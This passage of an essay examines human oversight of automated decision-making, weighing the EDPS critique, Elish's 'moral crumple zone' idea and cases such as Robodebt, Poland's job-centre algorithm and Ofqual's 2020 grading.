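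Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach for Europe as well.

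His diagnosis fits the bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm. It fits the child-protection trial less well, because staff with a score seemed to make better decisions. His remedy suits both, since it requires evidence about the particular arrangement. But an agency that must prove its case first will also be slower to adopt tools that help.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a similar critique, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed, including that a system will hand over unusual cases, that reviewers have the authority and tools to override it, that they know when to step in, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the EDPS wants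 organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

The document's example of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes does not support its point. It blames the crashes partly on overreliance on automation, but by its own account the pilots distrusted the software that pushed the nose down and lacked the information and training to override it. They needed better controls and instructions, and a warning against trusting the software would have helped them little.

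The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use it, and intentions that fit the role. These are reasonable minimum conditions, but they do not guarantee good corrections. Participants in the used-car experiment could override the AI freely and saw much the same evidence as it did, but still lowered its accuracy.

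The condition about intentions may be the hardest to meet. A study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, summarised by the EDPS, included experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so reviewers like them offer little protection against an employer who benefits from the bias.

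### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame when a technical system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the person nearest to the accident, so people blame the operator, even one who had little control over what happened, and the company and its technology appear sound.

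One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to take over in an emergency. The EDPS quotes her view that people are bad at such last-minute handovers. Bainbridge had made the same point about plant operators. Elish adds a discussion of what happens afterwards, when investigators and the public look for someone to hold responsible.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a more mixed case. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her, and the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. American accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company. The driver could have looked at the road, so some of the blame was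 fair. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, a kind of task that people are known to do badly.

Elish's idea seriously challenges the argument from answerability. A named reviewer helps the public only if that person could have acted differently. Otherwise the organisation has someone to blame and less reason to repair the system. A rule that makes reviewers answerable should therefore also make managers answerable for the time, information and authority they give reviewers.

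### Public cases of nominal review

Case reports can show how review fails inside a real organisation, including details an experiment would leave out, such as an instruction from a manager. They cannot show how often it fails, because a case usually becomes public when something has gone wrong, and an official who quietly corrects a mistake gives nobody a reason to hold an inquiry. They also seldom show what would have happened without a reviewer.

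Between 2014 and 2019, according to the EDPS, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but this authority was mostly formal. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the output was hard to check against the individual's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Greater awareness or skill would not have helped advisers whose managers banned overrides.

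The evidence from Durham, in England, is weaker. In 2017 the police there began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge someone or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool. But following the tool shows automation bias only if the officers had evidence against its rating, and the EDPS does not report that they did.

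The EDPS does not report, for either case, how often staff changed the result or how long they spent on it. The time spent would be more informative, because an official who closes a 50-page file after ten seconds cannot have reviewed it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, combined a faulty rule with pressure not to question it. It compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two seemed to disagree. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over accuracy. Managers had set those targets, though the EDPS describes the problem as one of staff intentions.

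The method itself was wrong, so checking the sums more carefully would not have been enough. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits. A reviewer would see the mistake by listening to the claimant and looking at the payslips, but not by repeating the calculation.

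That is the strongest practical support here for a right to be heard. It also shows the limit of correcting cases one by one, since an official could have corrected a hundred such debts and still left the same rule in place for everyone else.

The grading algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used in 2020 raised a similar problem. It adjusted students' results based on their school's past performance, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Teachers' predictions can be too generous, so that figure is not an error rate. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements. A reviewer reading one student's file could not have decided whether a school's past results should count against its current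 students. Someone had to decide that before the algorithm graded anyone, and that is when Green wants agencies to justify themselves in public.
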